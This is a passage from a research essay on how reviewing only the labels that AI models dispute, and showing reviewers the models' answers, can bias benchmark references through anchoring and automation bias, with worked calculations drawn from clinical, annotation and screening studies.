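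The expert had earlier rejected 40 proposals. In 17 of these cases the system chose the same mixture again, and it rated six of those choices trustworthy. The expert reviewed the six, knowing the rating, and reversed the earlier verdict in five (83%). In the other 23 cases the system proposed a different mixture, and the expert agreed with six (26%), rejected 14 and was undecided about three. The 14 rejections do not show that the original proposals were right, since the expert had already found those unsatisfactory.

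Dartsi and colleagues worried that the five reversals might reflect confirmation bias, so they gave all 17 repeated choices to a second expert who did not know the system's ratings. This expert trusted four of the six choices that the system had rated trustworthy, while the informed expert had trusted five. The authors concluded that the reversals were genuine reassessments. The result fits that view, but six cases are too few to reveal a moderate bias.

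### What an acceptance rate can mean

For a task with two possible answers, the acceptance rate mixes the model's accuracy on the flagged cases with two properties of the reviewer. Let *q* again be the share of flagged cases in which the model is right. Let *h* be the chance that the reviewer accepts a correction that is right, and *f* the chance that the reviewer accepts one that is wrong. Then

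*a* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*

A perfect reviewer has *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, so *a* equals *q*. Taking a 43% acceptance rate as evidence that the model was right in 43% of the disagreements assumes such a reviewer. The rate would also be 43% if the model was right in only 20% of them and the reviewer accepted 95% of the right corrections and 30% of the wrong ones (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.43). For the 88 flagged drug labels, the two possibilities look like this:

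| | Perfect reviewer, model right in 43% | *h* = 0.95, *f* = 0.30, model right in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels that were wrong | 38 | 18 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 38 | 17 |
| Right labels spoiled | 0 | 21 |
| Labels changed in total | 38 | 38 |
| Wrong labels left after review | 0 | 22 |

In the second column, the review makes the reference labels slightly less accurate. If all the unflagged labels were right, the original labels would have been about 98.3% accurate, but the published calculation would still give 96.3%. The total of 38 changes can't distinguish this case from the one in the first column.

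A review improves the labels only if it corrects more of them than it spoils, which requires *qh* > (1 − *q*)*f*, or equivalently *h*/*f* > (1 − *q*)/*q*. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) derives the same rule for language models that reconsider their own answers after another source disagrees. If 90% of a model's first answers are right, reconsidering them lowers its accuracy unless it revises wrong answers at nine or more times the rate at which it revises right ones. The required ratio is usually lower for flagged labels, because disagreement tends to be more common on doubtful labels. In the second column above, the reviewer needs a ratio of 4 but has one of about 3.2.

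Measuring *h* and *f* requires cases whose correct answer is known independently of the review. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes close. Clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis, which the researchers scored against a reference. The first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 assessments. The clinicians accepted the recommendation in 395 of these (79.2%), and the recommendation was right in 379 of the 395.

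In 33 of the 104 rejections, the clinician's final diagnosis was right, so the AI must have been wrong. In the other 71, the final diagnosis was wrong, and the published totals do not show whether the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in all 71, *h* is 100% and *f* is 13%. If it was right in all 71, *h* is 84% and *f* is 33%. These clinicians were therefore good at recognising right recommendations, accepting at least 84% of them, but they also accepted between 13% and 33% of the wrong ones.

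If the fourth reviewer in the rheumatology study had behaved like them, a 43% acceptance rate would mean that the models were right in only about 20% to 35% of the flagged cases. This is a rough illustration, since revising one's own reading of an image differs from checking someone else's label against an abstract. But it suggests that the values in the second column are plausible. A research team can measure its own reviewer's *f* by planting wrong corrections among the flagged cases, and experiments on anchoring can show whether seeing the model's answer raises *f*.

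The formula also implies that a low acceptance rate need not reflect healthy scepticism. In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations that differed from their first diagnosis, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. The professors may have been harder to persuade, but their first diagnoses may also have been better, in which case a larger share of the recommendations that contradicted them were wrong.

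### Toward the model or away from it

When there are only two possible answers and reviewers recheck only the cases where the model disagrees with the label, any change moves the label to the model's answer. Similarly, discrepant analysis can never lower a new test's scores. The review of the drug labels used this design, so all 38 changes necessarily favoured the models.

With more than two classes, a reviewer can also choose a third answer. But the model and the label already disagree in every flagged case, so a success for the model can only become a failure if someone also reviews the cases where they agree.

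The second look at ImageNet did include such cases, because Kisel and colleagues selected images by whether their new labels contained the original ImageNet label, regardless of GPT-4o's answer. On the single-label images, the accepted disagreements alone should have raised GPT-4o's score by about 27 percentage points, but it rose by 21, from 34.4% to 55.2%. One likely reason is that annotators also overturned some labels that GPT-4o had matched.

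Scores could also fall under the earlier, larger relabelling. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 90.1% to 90.0%, while GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. The new scoring accepted any of an image's labels as correct, which tends to raise every model's score, so even a tiny fall means that a good number of EVA-02's answers once marked correct were now marked wrong. A model also influenced this relabelling, because the annotation tool displayed the 20 classes that an image model rated most likely. Volkov and colleagues used a similar display when they extended the work to all 50,000 validation images, and they acknowledge that such predictions may nudge annotators.

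The chemistry study provides a small example of what a review of only the flagged cases can miss. In 11 cases, the system repeated a proposal that the first expert had rejected, but rated it untrustworthy. The system and the expert agreed, so there was no reason to review these cases again. A second expert, who judged them without knowing the ratings, trusted two of the 11. The second expert may have been mistaken, but if not, the first expert and the system were both wrong about those two, and a review of disagreements would have missed them.

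### From one class to another

Direction can also mean whether a label changes from positive to negative or from negative to positive. Even a few changes can matter when one class is rare.

*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* used 790 references on stem cell treatment for heart attacks, 98 of which were originally labelled "include". After an AI-assisted review, the researchers changed five of these to "exclude", leaving 93. The main text doesn't report how many labels were flagged, so it gives no acceptance rate.

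A model that had excluded all five references could reach a sensitivity of at most 94.9% on the original labels (93 of 98 references), but 100% on the revised labels. Its specificity would rise only slightly, for example by about 0.04 percentage points from 95%, because the revision would add just five correct exclusions among almost 700 excluded references. The paper reports a sensitivity of 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it screened 100 abstracts at a time. If Gemini had excluded the five references in those runs, its sensitivity on the original labels would have been at most 94.9%.

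These changes lower the original labels' scores much less than they can raise the model's. When scored against the revised reference, the original labels still include all 93 eligible references, and their specificity is 99.3% (692/697).

Changing labels from negative to positive can make the original human labels look much less accurate. In the study of long-term care residence, human readers at Johns Hopkins marked 48 of 1,067 notes as positive. Measured against those labels, GPT-4 Turbo had 41 false positives and three false negatives. A second reading found that the human readers had been wrong in 35 of the 41 and two of the three. Goodman and colleagues left their published scores unchanged because they had reread only the disagreements. If they had corrected the labels, the number of positive notes would have risen from 48 to 81, and the human readers would have missed 35 of those 81.

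| | Original labels | After changing 37 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 48/1,067 (4.5%) | 81/1,067 (7.6%) |
| Model's sensitivity | 45/48 (94%) | 80/81 (99%) |
| Model's specificity | 978/1,019 (96%) | 980/986 (99%) |
| Model's precision | 45/86 (52%) | 80/86 (93%) |
| Original labels' sensitivity | 100% by definition | 46/81 (57%) |
| Original labels' specificity | 100% by definition | 984/986 (99.8%) |

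The model's precision nearly doubles, and the human readers, who had been perfect by definition, now miss more than two in five of the patients they were looking for. Their overall accuracy would still be 96.5%, which gives little sign of these misses. Even if all 37 corrections were right, the model's sensitivity of 99% would probably be too high, because nobody reread the 978 notes that both the model and the human reader had called negative. If 1% of those notes mentioned a stay that both had missed, the model's sensitivity would be about 88%.

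When a label changes from positive to negative to match the model, the original label becomes a false positive and the model's answer is no longer a false negative. When a label changes from negative to positive, the original label becomes a false negative and the model's false positive becomes a true positive. If positives are rare, a few false negatives can lower sensitivity substantially, while a few false positives barely affect specificity but can greatly reduce precision. With "drug" as the positive class, the 37 rheumatology trials changed from drug to non-drug lower the original labels' specificity to 93.9% (572/609), while sensitivity is 99.8% (410/411). Neither class is rare in this dataset, so the prevalence of drug trials falls only modestly, from 43.8% to 40.3%.

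An overall acceptance rate can hide a large difference between the two directions in which labels can change. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used two collections of news summaries labelled for whether they contained anything the article did not support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the same summaries. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed 141 cases in which at least one model contradicted the label. They could see the original label and both models' reasons. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how often they adopted the answer that contradicted the label.

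| Who contradicted the label | Model found unsupported content | Model found none | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 3 of 3 | 1 of 19 | 4 of 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 26 of 31 | 0 of 4 | 26 of 35 |
| Both models | 43 of 44 | 27 of 40 | 70 of 84 |
| Total | 72 of 78 | 28 of 63 | 100 of 141 |

The reviewers accepted 92% of the suggestions that a summary contained unsupported content and 44% of the suggestions that it did not. When only one model objected to a label, they accepted 74% of Gemini's suggestions and 18% of GPT-5 Mini's (last column). Nearly all of that gap is due to direction, since most of Gemini's suggestions in these cases were to add the unsupported-content label and most of GPT-5 Mini's were to remove it. Among suggestions in the same direction, the two models had similar acceptance rates, though some of the counts are tiny. The share of summaries labelled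 as containing unsupported content rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in one collection and from 18.4% to 20.5% in the other.

The tie-break gave the models a further advantage. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes settled the label: one from each reviewer, one from the original label and one from each model. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so if the two models agreed with each other, they could outvote the original label and decide the label used to score them.

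### Why changes run one way

When labels change mostly in one direction, people may have interpreted an unclear definition differently. Vinatier and colleagues found that many corrections for data sharing reflected disagreement about what a category covers. The same disagreement could arise over whether a trial tested a drug, since one reader might count a dietary supplement as a drug and another might not. If the first reviewers used the broader meaning and the fourth reviewer used the narrower one, nearly every change would go from drug to non-drug, even though nobody had misread anything.

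The five changed screening labels probably have a similar explanation. The paper does not regard them as screening errors and attributes them to the original review's practice of keeping every publication linked to an eligible trial, such as protocols and sub-studies. This explanation does not fit well with the prompt, which told the models to include protocols and secondary analyses of eligible trials. Either way, it would be unfair to count the five as human mistakes, because the original labels recorded something slightly different from what the researchers wanted to measure.

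A team can also respond to an unclear definition by rewriting the prompt. Goodman and colleagues first tested their model at the University of Maryland's hospitals, where it produced 21 apparent false alarms. Six involved independent housing for older people, and others involved recovery homes or plans for future care. The team clarified the prompt but did not change the labels. At Johns Hopkins, there were fewer disagreements with the clarified prompt than there had been with the original, and most of those were human errors.

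Those errors look like a systematic human weakness. A long admission note may mention a nursing home once, in an abbreviation, and a hurried reader is more likely to miss the mention than to imagine it, so corrections will run from negative to positive. The model quoted the passage behind each answer. The researchers checked the quotations for all the disagreements at both sites and for 50 other notes, and every one was accurate, which makes it more believable that the 35 missed stays were real.

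People also make predictable mistakes with numbers. Some of the rheumatology abstracts gave only the size of each treatment group, so the total had to be added up. Single human reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate on these abstracts than on the others, while the models were 3 to 6 points less accurate. Adjudication corrected most of the human errors, but the final human labels were still 97% accurate where a calculation was needed, compared with 99.9% elsewhere. A reader can check corrections to these labels by adding up the group sizes, without having to trust the model or the reviewer.

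The model may instead lean toward one kind of answer and influence the reviewer to do the same. All eight models in the rheumatology study received the same prompt, including its definition of a drug and five worked examples. If that prompt favoured a narrow reading of "drug", several models would lean toward "non-drug", and the fourth reviewer would see that reading in their justifications. Agreement among four models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people who reached their views separately. Similarly, a model that readily flags errors gives reviewers many specific passages to consider, and they may find it easier to agree that a quoted sentence is unsupported than to declare a whole summary free of errors. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the models' reasons and quoted passages influenced the reviewers' decisions.

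Reporting flags and acceptances separately for each direction would help distinguish these explanations. Courvoisier and colleagues report the direction of the 38 changes but not of the 88 flags. If 80 of the 88 flags had been on "drug" labels, the reviewer would have accepted 37 of 80 suggestions to change "drug" to "non-drug" and one of eight in the other direction, and most of the imbalance would have come from the models. If the flags had split evenly, the reviewer would have accepted 37 of 44 suggestions to change "drug" to "non-drug" and one of 44 in the other direction. In that case, either the models' "non-drug" answers were almost always right and their "drug" answers almost always wrong, or the reviewer strongly preferred "non-drug".

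## Whether annotators shift toward an answer they have been shown

Researchers can tell whether a model's answer swayed a reviewer only if they know what the reviewer would have decided without seeing it. Several groups have tried to measure this effect, and their results range from a doubling of agreement with the model to almost no change.

### Three reasons for the same change

Suppose a hospital note reads: "Admitted from Oakwood with confusion. Staff report poor appetite for two weeks." The original label is "no long-term care", and a model answers "long-term care". The note is ambiguous because Oakwood could be a nursing home or a block of flats for independent older people. A reviewer who can see the model's answer changes the label to "long-term care".

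A shift toward the model's answer is a justified correction if evidence in the note led the reviewer to the new label. For example, the reviewer might read on and find a medication chart signed by Oakwood's nurses. The model may have prompted the second look, but another reader who found the chart would reach the same conclusion without knowing the model's answer.

Anchoring is a shift of judgement toward a value or answer that a person has already seen. An anchored reviewer may read the whole note carefully, find the evidence evenly balanced, and choose "long-term care" because they had already seen it as the model's answer. If that answer had been hidden, the same reviewer would have kept the original label. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what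 percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel carried no information about the answer. The original label can also act as an anchor, making a reviewer more likely to keep it.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. In the example, the reviewer knows that the model is usually right and changes the label without looking for evidence such as a medication chart. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. Reviewing only the cases where the model and the label disagree makes the second kind of error unavoidable, because it leaves out cases where both are wrong in the same way. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that automation bias affects experts as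 well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Automation bias can improve the labels. If a model is right in 90% of the flagged cases and a reviewer working alone would be right in 80%, accepting every suggestion produces more accurate labels than relying on the reviewer's own judgment. But the labels for those cases would then be copies of the model's answers, so scoring the model against them would not measure its accuracy.

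### What an experiment needs

All three reviewers changed the label from "no" to "yes", so their records look the same. To tell a justified correction from the other two, an experiment needs a group that labels the same cases without seeing the output, because a mistake that matches the model's could otherwise be one that people make anyway. It also needs cases where the researchers know the output is wrong, because otherwise a shift toward the output could mean that the model drew attention to things people had missed.

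In the formula for the acceptance rate, *f* was the chance that a reviewer accepts a wrong correction. Let *f*₀ be the chance that a reviewer who has not seen the model's answer gives the same wrong answer. The harm from showing the answer is *f* − *f*₀. If reviewers accept 30% of wrong corrections but would have given the same wrong answer in 25% of those cases without seeing it, showing the model's answer adds 5 percentage points of error.

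Separating anchoring from automation bias also requires evidence about how people worked, such as whether they opened the note and how long they spent on it. The distinction matters less for a revised reference, because both biases shift labels toward the model's answers.

### Pre-annotation before language models

Linguists encountered this problem when they began using software to draft labels for people to correct, a practice known as pre-annotation. Berzak and colleagues (2016) studied people who edited the output of a parser, a program that marks the grammatical structure of sentences. They found a clear anchoring effect, which lowered the quality of the labels and made the parser look more accurate than it was.

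*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews other early findings. Fort and Sagot reported in 2010 that errors left after pre-annotation are more systematic than those of unaided annotators, which tend to be random. Lingren and colleagues tested pre-annotation on clinical notes and trial announcements in 2012 and 2014. Beck and colleagues caution that studies like these often judged quality by how well annotators agreed with one another, which can make the labels look better than they are when everyone started from the same draft.

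### An experiment with an unaided group

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that suggestions shift labels. Paid online workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

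One group worked without suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the answer form. The team also repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and with a second set of conversations from Boston. The preprint lists 410 annotators and the conference version by Schroeder and colleagues lists 350, but both give about 7,000 annotations.

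The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the tags came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

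Part of the jump in the first row probably comes from the majority rule. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label, and seeing it suggested raises that to 65%. The chance that at least three of them choose it then rises from 41% to 76%. A majority vote amplifies an influence that all the annotators share, even though it cancels out mistakes they make separately.

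Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of human labels, using F1, a combination of precision and recall that is low if either of them is low. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The increase varied by theme. For community organisations' role in health education, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while for discussion of life after the pandemic it stayed at 0.81.

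The suggestions also changed the apparent ranking of personal motivations in the conversations. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest motivation. With GPT-4's tags in view, annotators found 19, and the motivation tied for second most common.

The shift seems more likely to reflect anchoring or real persuasion than carelessness. Annotators who saw suggestions spent longer on each excerpt than those who didn't (66 to 91 seconds, compared with 54), although they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as annotators without suggestions.

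But the experiment can't show how much of the shift was a mistake, because these themes have no settled right answer. Someone choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one that applies, so a suggestion may have been a useful reminder. However, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) more closely than either model's labels matched those of the unaided annotators. The two models may apply the themes in a similar way that differs from most people's, in which case the suggestions replaced one interpretation with another. The annotators were also not specialists, and they were labelling the excerpts for the first time rather than reconsidering an existing label. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions better.

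### An experiment with planted errors

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with definite answers. Each screen showed a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant decided whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves and had expert labels for every table, so they knew which statements were wrong.

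Each participant saw ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The results were based on the remaining seven tables, for which four of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers also varied whether participants had to enter the right value after rejecting a suggestion, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus.

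Participants caught some kinds of wrong suggestion much more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules about which figures count. If each of the four wrong suggestions was a different type of error, participants accepted about a third overall, which is at the top of the 13% to 33% range for the clinicians in the ear study.

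On one table, participants made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct suggestion. Seeing why it was right required knowing about two methods of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Anyone who deferred to the machine would have got it right. Both results suggest that many participants checked the suggestions but went wrong because they did not know the rules. They also spent the same time, about 55 seconds, on screens they got right and screens they got wrong.

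In this experiment *f* is roughly a third, but *f*₀ is unknown because, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, they had no group working without suggestions. People who misunderstood the rules might have picked the same wrong figures on their own.

The comparisons between groups do not have this problem, because the researchers assigned participants at random. Having to type a replacement value made participants reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. The abstract stresses the extra wrong suggestions they accepted, but overall accuracy was slightly higher in this group (68% against 66%), though a regression showed no difference. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect.

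Attitudes to AI made more difference. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about a week earlier, those who thought well of AI and automation missed more errors. This is only a correlation, but it matters for choosing who reviews labels. Beck and colleagues note that AI researchers probably hold more favourable views than most people and may therefore miss errors when they evaluate automated systems.

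### Clinicians given wrong advice

Similar experiments with clinicians test diagnosis rather than labelling, though reading an image and assigning it a category is much the same task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

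| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The columns compare different mammograms, all read with a suggestion, so some of the gap could reflect harder images. But difficulty alone is very unlikely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points.

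*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* comes closer to the ideal design because its participants interpreted radiographs before and after seeing an AI's decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. These losses are far smaller than the gaps in the mammography study, perhaps partly because the participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

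Experience seems to help, but how much differs between studies. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from photographs of the eardrum. Wrong advice lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. In the mammography study, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Outside medicine, *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites an experiment in which a language model's draft labels made annotators less accurate when the model was wrong.

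### Evidence of little or no shift

The most relevant opposing evidence comes from expert annotators. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that turns cancer pathology reports into structured records. Two pathologists labelled 893 reports by editing a language model's draft, and a third settled their disagreements. The team scored the system against these labels, so anchoring could have inflated its 92% accuracy.

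To test for anchoring, the same two pathologists also labelled 196 of the reports without the draft. Chow and colleagues compared kappa with and without the draft for 93 combinations of annotator, cancer type and field. The mean difference was +0.015 and the median was zero. Kappa rose in 14 combinations, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 72. They concluded that the draft did not systematically anchor the annotators.

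Few teams check how well annotators agree without a shared draft. A draft can create agreement among people who would agree poorly on their own, but this check ruled that out, because agreement was about as high without the draft. Pathology reports usually state the tumour's size or grade outright, which leaves less room for a suggestion to influence the reader than a conversation about vaccines does.

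Kappa can stay the same, however, while both annotators' labels move toward the model's. In the invented example below, two annotators label 100 reports with and without a draft. Each annotator is the one who says "yes" in half of their disagreements, and seeing the draft leads both to change the same five reports from "no" to "yes".

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
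| Without the draft | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.80 |
| With the draft | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 |

Kappa differs by only 0.002, but the model now matches five more of the agreed labels, so its measured accuracy on them rises by about 5 percentage points.

An average over 93 combinations can also hide a few large shifts. Among the 21 combinations in which kappa changed, the average difference would be about +0.07, and rises and falls would still offset each other within that average. The 72 combinations with no change offer only limited reassurance. The 196 reports cover ten cancer types, or about 20 reports per type, so if the draft was right about 92% of the time, a typical field would have only one or two wrong drafts per type. An annotator who accepted a wrong draft could easily have made the same choice unaided, or have changed kappa too little to notice.

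The two arms were not independent either. Using the same people and the same reports has the advantage of removing differences between annotators, but it lets memory carry over. A pathologist who had edited the draft of a report might remember the answer when labelling it again, which would make the arms look alike even if the draft had influenced both. The main text gives neither the order of the arms nor the interval between them. Both pathologists are also authors of the paper and presumably knew the purpose of the unaided arm.

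A more direct test would count how often each pathologist's labels matched the draft in each arm, especially where the draft was wrong. Without those counts, the result is good evidence that the draft did not produce the high agreement, but weaker evidence that it did not change the labels.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller test, in which two annotators checked a model's judgements about the emotions that 40 texts might evoke. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. A test with two people and 40 texts is too small to detect a moderate shift, but the small fall is still hard to reconcile with the doubling that Schroeder and colleagues found on an equally subjective task.

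*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in clinical care, reports a negative result. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not, and the notes showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. However, those physicians could see and question their patients. A reviewer with one ambiguous note has no other source of information, so the model's answer may influence the reviewer more.

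### When everyone has seen the same output

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, measured both accuracy and agreement in a randomised study. Some cancer drugs that activate the immune system also inflame organs such as the lungs or bowel, and hospital staff read patients' notes to record these side effects. Sixteen research coordinators and a nurse labelled 20 notes, split into two matched sets. Each person labelled one set with the AI's answers already filled in and the other by hand in a spreadsheet, in random order.

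For each of six side effects, the annotators recorded its severity, whether the clinician attributed it to the drug, and how certain the clinician was. The researchers compared these labels with a reference from an earlier phase of the project. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle many annotators at once.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on current severity, first set of notes (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.85 |
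| Agreement on current severity, second set of notes (alpha) | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of severity grades | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy of attribution | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy of certainty | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| Notes with all six current severity grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Median time per note | 7.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

The assistance saved a lot of time and made the staff somewhat more accurate. The gain in accuracy was clear for attribution but uncertain for severity, since only 8 of the 14 people whose accuracy changed did better with the AI (*P* = 0.79), although the share of notes with every current grade right rose (*P* = 0.045). Some of the benefit may have come from the interface, which, unlike the spreadsheet, highlighted the relevant passages and gave brief reasons.

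Agreement rose far more than accuracy. On the first set of notes, alpha went from barely above chance to near the top of the scale, while the accuracy of severity grades across both sets improved by about 4 percentage points. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the increased agreement to annotators anchoring on the AI's suggestions. They see value in the consistency but say their study could not distinguish it from complacency. Doing so would require separate accuracy figures for the items the AI got wrong, but the published results combine them with the items it got right.

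Agreement normally counts as evidence of quality because people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But annotators who are shown the same wrong suggestion can all accept it. Seventeen people who accepted every suggestion would have an alpha of 1 even if a fifth of the suggestions were wrong.

The team's preparatory study shows how hard such figures are to interpret. Two coordinators used the system on 299 notes, and their severity grades agreed more closely with the model's (mean kappa 0.89) than with each other's (0.80). This would happen if both started from the model's draft and edited it differently, but also if the model was nearly always right and each coordinator occasionally made a separate mistake.

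*From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes* (Wiśniewski, Szczupak and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers have described success in spinal cord stimulation, a treatment for chronic pain, provides an extreme case. ChatGPT made an initial decision on whether to include each of 5,719 publications, and two authors then separately checked all the decisions. They agreed on 99.77% of the publications (kappa 0.995). The abstract presents this as agreement between two authors who screened independently and doesn't mention the AI.

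The figures look quite different when the table records what each reviewer did to the AI's decisions.

| | Reviewer 2 kept the AI's decision | Reviewer 2 changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 kept the AI's decision | 5,706 | 9 |
| Reviewer 1 changed it | 4 | 0 |

Reviewer 1 changed four decisions and Reviewer 2 changed nine, with no overlap. Kappa for this table is about −0.001, so the reviewers agreed no better than chance on which of the AI's decisions were wrong, although they agreed almost perfectly on which publications to include.

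Wiśniewski and colleagues read the full text of the 13 disputed publications and included them all, but they do not report whether the reviewers had originally changed the AI's decisions from exclude to include or the reverse. If the AI had excluded all 13, every change was correct, but Reviewer 1 missed nine of the 13 errors and Reviewer 2 missed the other four. If the AI had included all 13, the reviewers withdrew all their changes, so two people checked 5,719 decisions and ultimately altered none.

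In the first of these cases, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping can roughly estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. One reviewer found four errors and the other found nine, with no overlap, so the estimate is (4 + 1)(9 + 1)/(0 + 1) − 1 = 49 errors in total, 36 of them undetected. This estimate is very imprecise, and it assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every error was equally easy to spot. If the AI's decisions swayed both reviewers on the same publications, the true number would be higher. Even with 49 errors, the AI would be right more than 99% of the time, so it may well have screened the publications accurately. But the kappa of 0.995 would have been just as high if both reviewers had left hundreds of wrong decisions unchanged.

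## Whether the model's reasoning informs or persuades

Most experiments on anchoring give people little more than an answer, but reviewers of disputed labels often see an argument too. In the rheumatology study, the fourth reviewer could read the models' justifications, and the reviewers of the news summaries saw both models' reasons. A sensible defence of this practice is that an argument gives the reviewer something to check.

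### The case for showing the reasoning

The defence rests on three premises:

1. The model's reasoning can point to a passage that the annotator missed.
2. The annotator can check that passage in the record.
3. A label changed after such a check rests on the record, not on the model.

If all three hold, it doesn't matter who or what found the passage. In the example of the patient from Oakwood, anyone who doubts the new label can read the medication chart. It also doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer by the reasoning it stated, because the chart is in the note either way. The study of long-term care residence came close to this ideal, since every quotation the researchers checked was accurate.

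But the first two premises are only about what can happen. To defend a revised reference, a team needs to know how often reviewers actually found something they had missed, and how often checking the model's reasoning stopped them from accepting a wrong answer.

### How often readers report an overlooked finding

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents each read mammograms of 223 breasts. They gave each breast a BI-RADS category, from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very likely cancer), and scored their own confidence. Four weeks later they reassessed the same images. This time they could see their first answers and the output of an AI system that marks suspicious areas and rates how suspicious they are. They revised 541 of the 2,230 readings and had to choose a reason each time.

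| Stated reason | Category changed | Only confidence changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 (36.6%) | 18 (5.5%) | 97 (17.9%) |
| Trust in the AI over the first judgement | 70 (32.4%) | 271 (83.4%) | 341 (63.0%) |
| Other or unclear | 67 (31.0%) | 36 (11.1%) | 103 (19.0%) |
| Total | 216 | 325 | 541 |

The last column makes the residents look more deferential than they were, because most of the changes affected only their confidence. Changes of category are more comparable to changed labels. The most common reason for changing a category was an overlooked finding, but this accounted for fewer than two in five of those changes. In another 70 readings, the residents said they had simply trusted the AI, although it had analysed only the two-dimensional mammograms and they also had three-dimensional images.

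The residents' exact agreement with the consensus of two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could easily be chance. Of the 216 changed categories, 131 moved closer to the experts' category and 80 moved further away. The improvement was larger for the most suspicious breasts, those that the experts placed in category 4 or 5. The share of these that the residents also placed in category 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

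Cîrlig and colleagues report the residents' reasons for their changes separately from whether those changes moved toward the experts. It would be useful to know whether changes prompted by an overlooked finding were right more often than changes based on trust. The reasons are also self-reported, and a resident swayed by the AI's marker might sincerely believe they had spotted something new. No group reread the images without the AI, so residents might have noticed some of the overlooked findings on a second reading even without its help.

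### Whether checking a passage exposes a wrong answer

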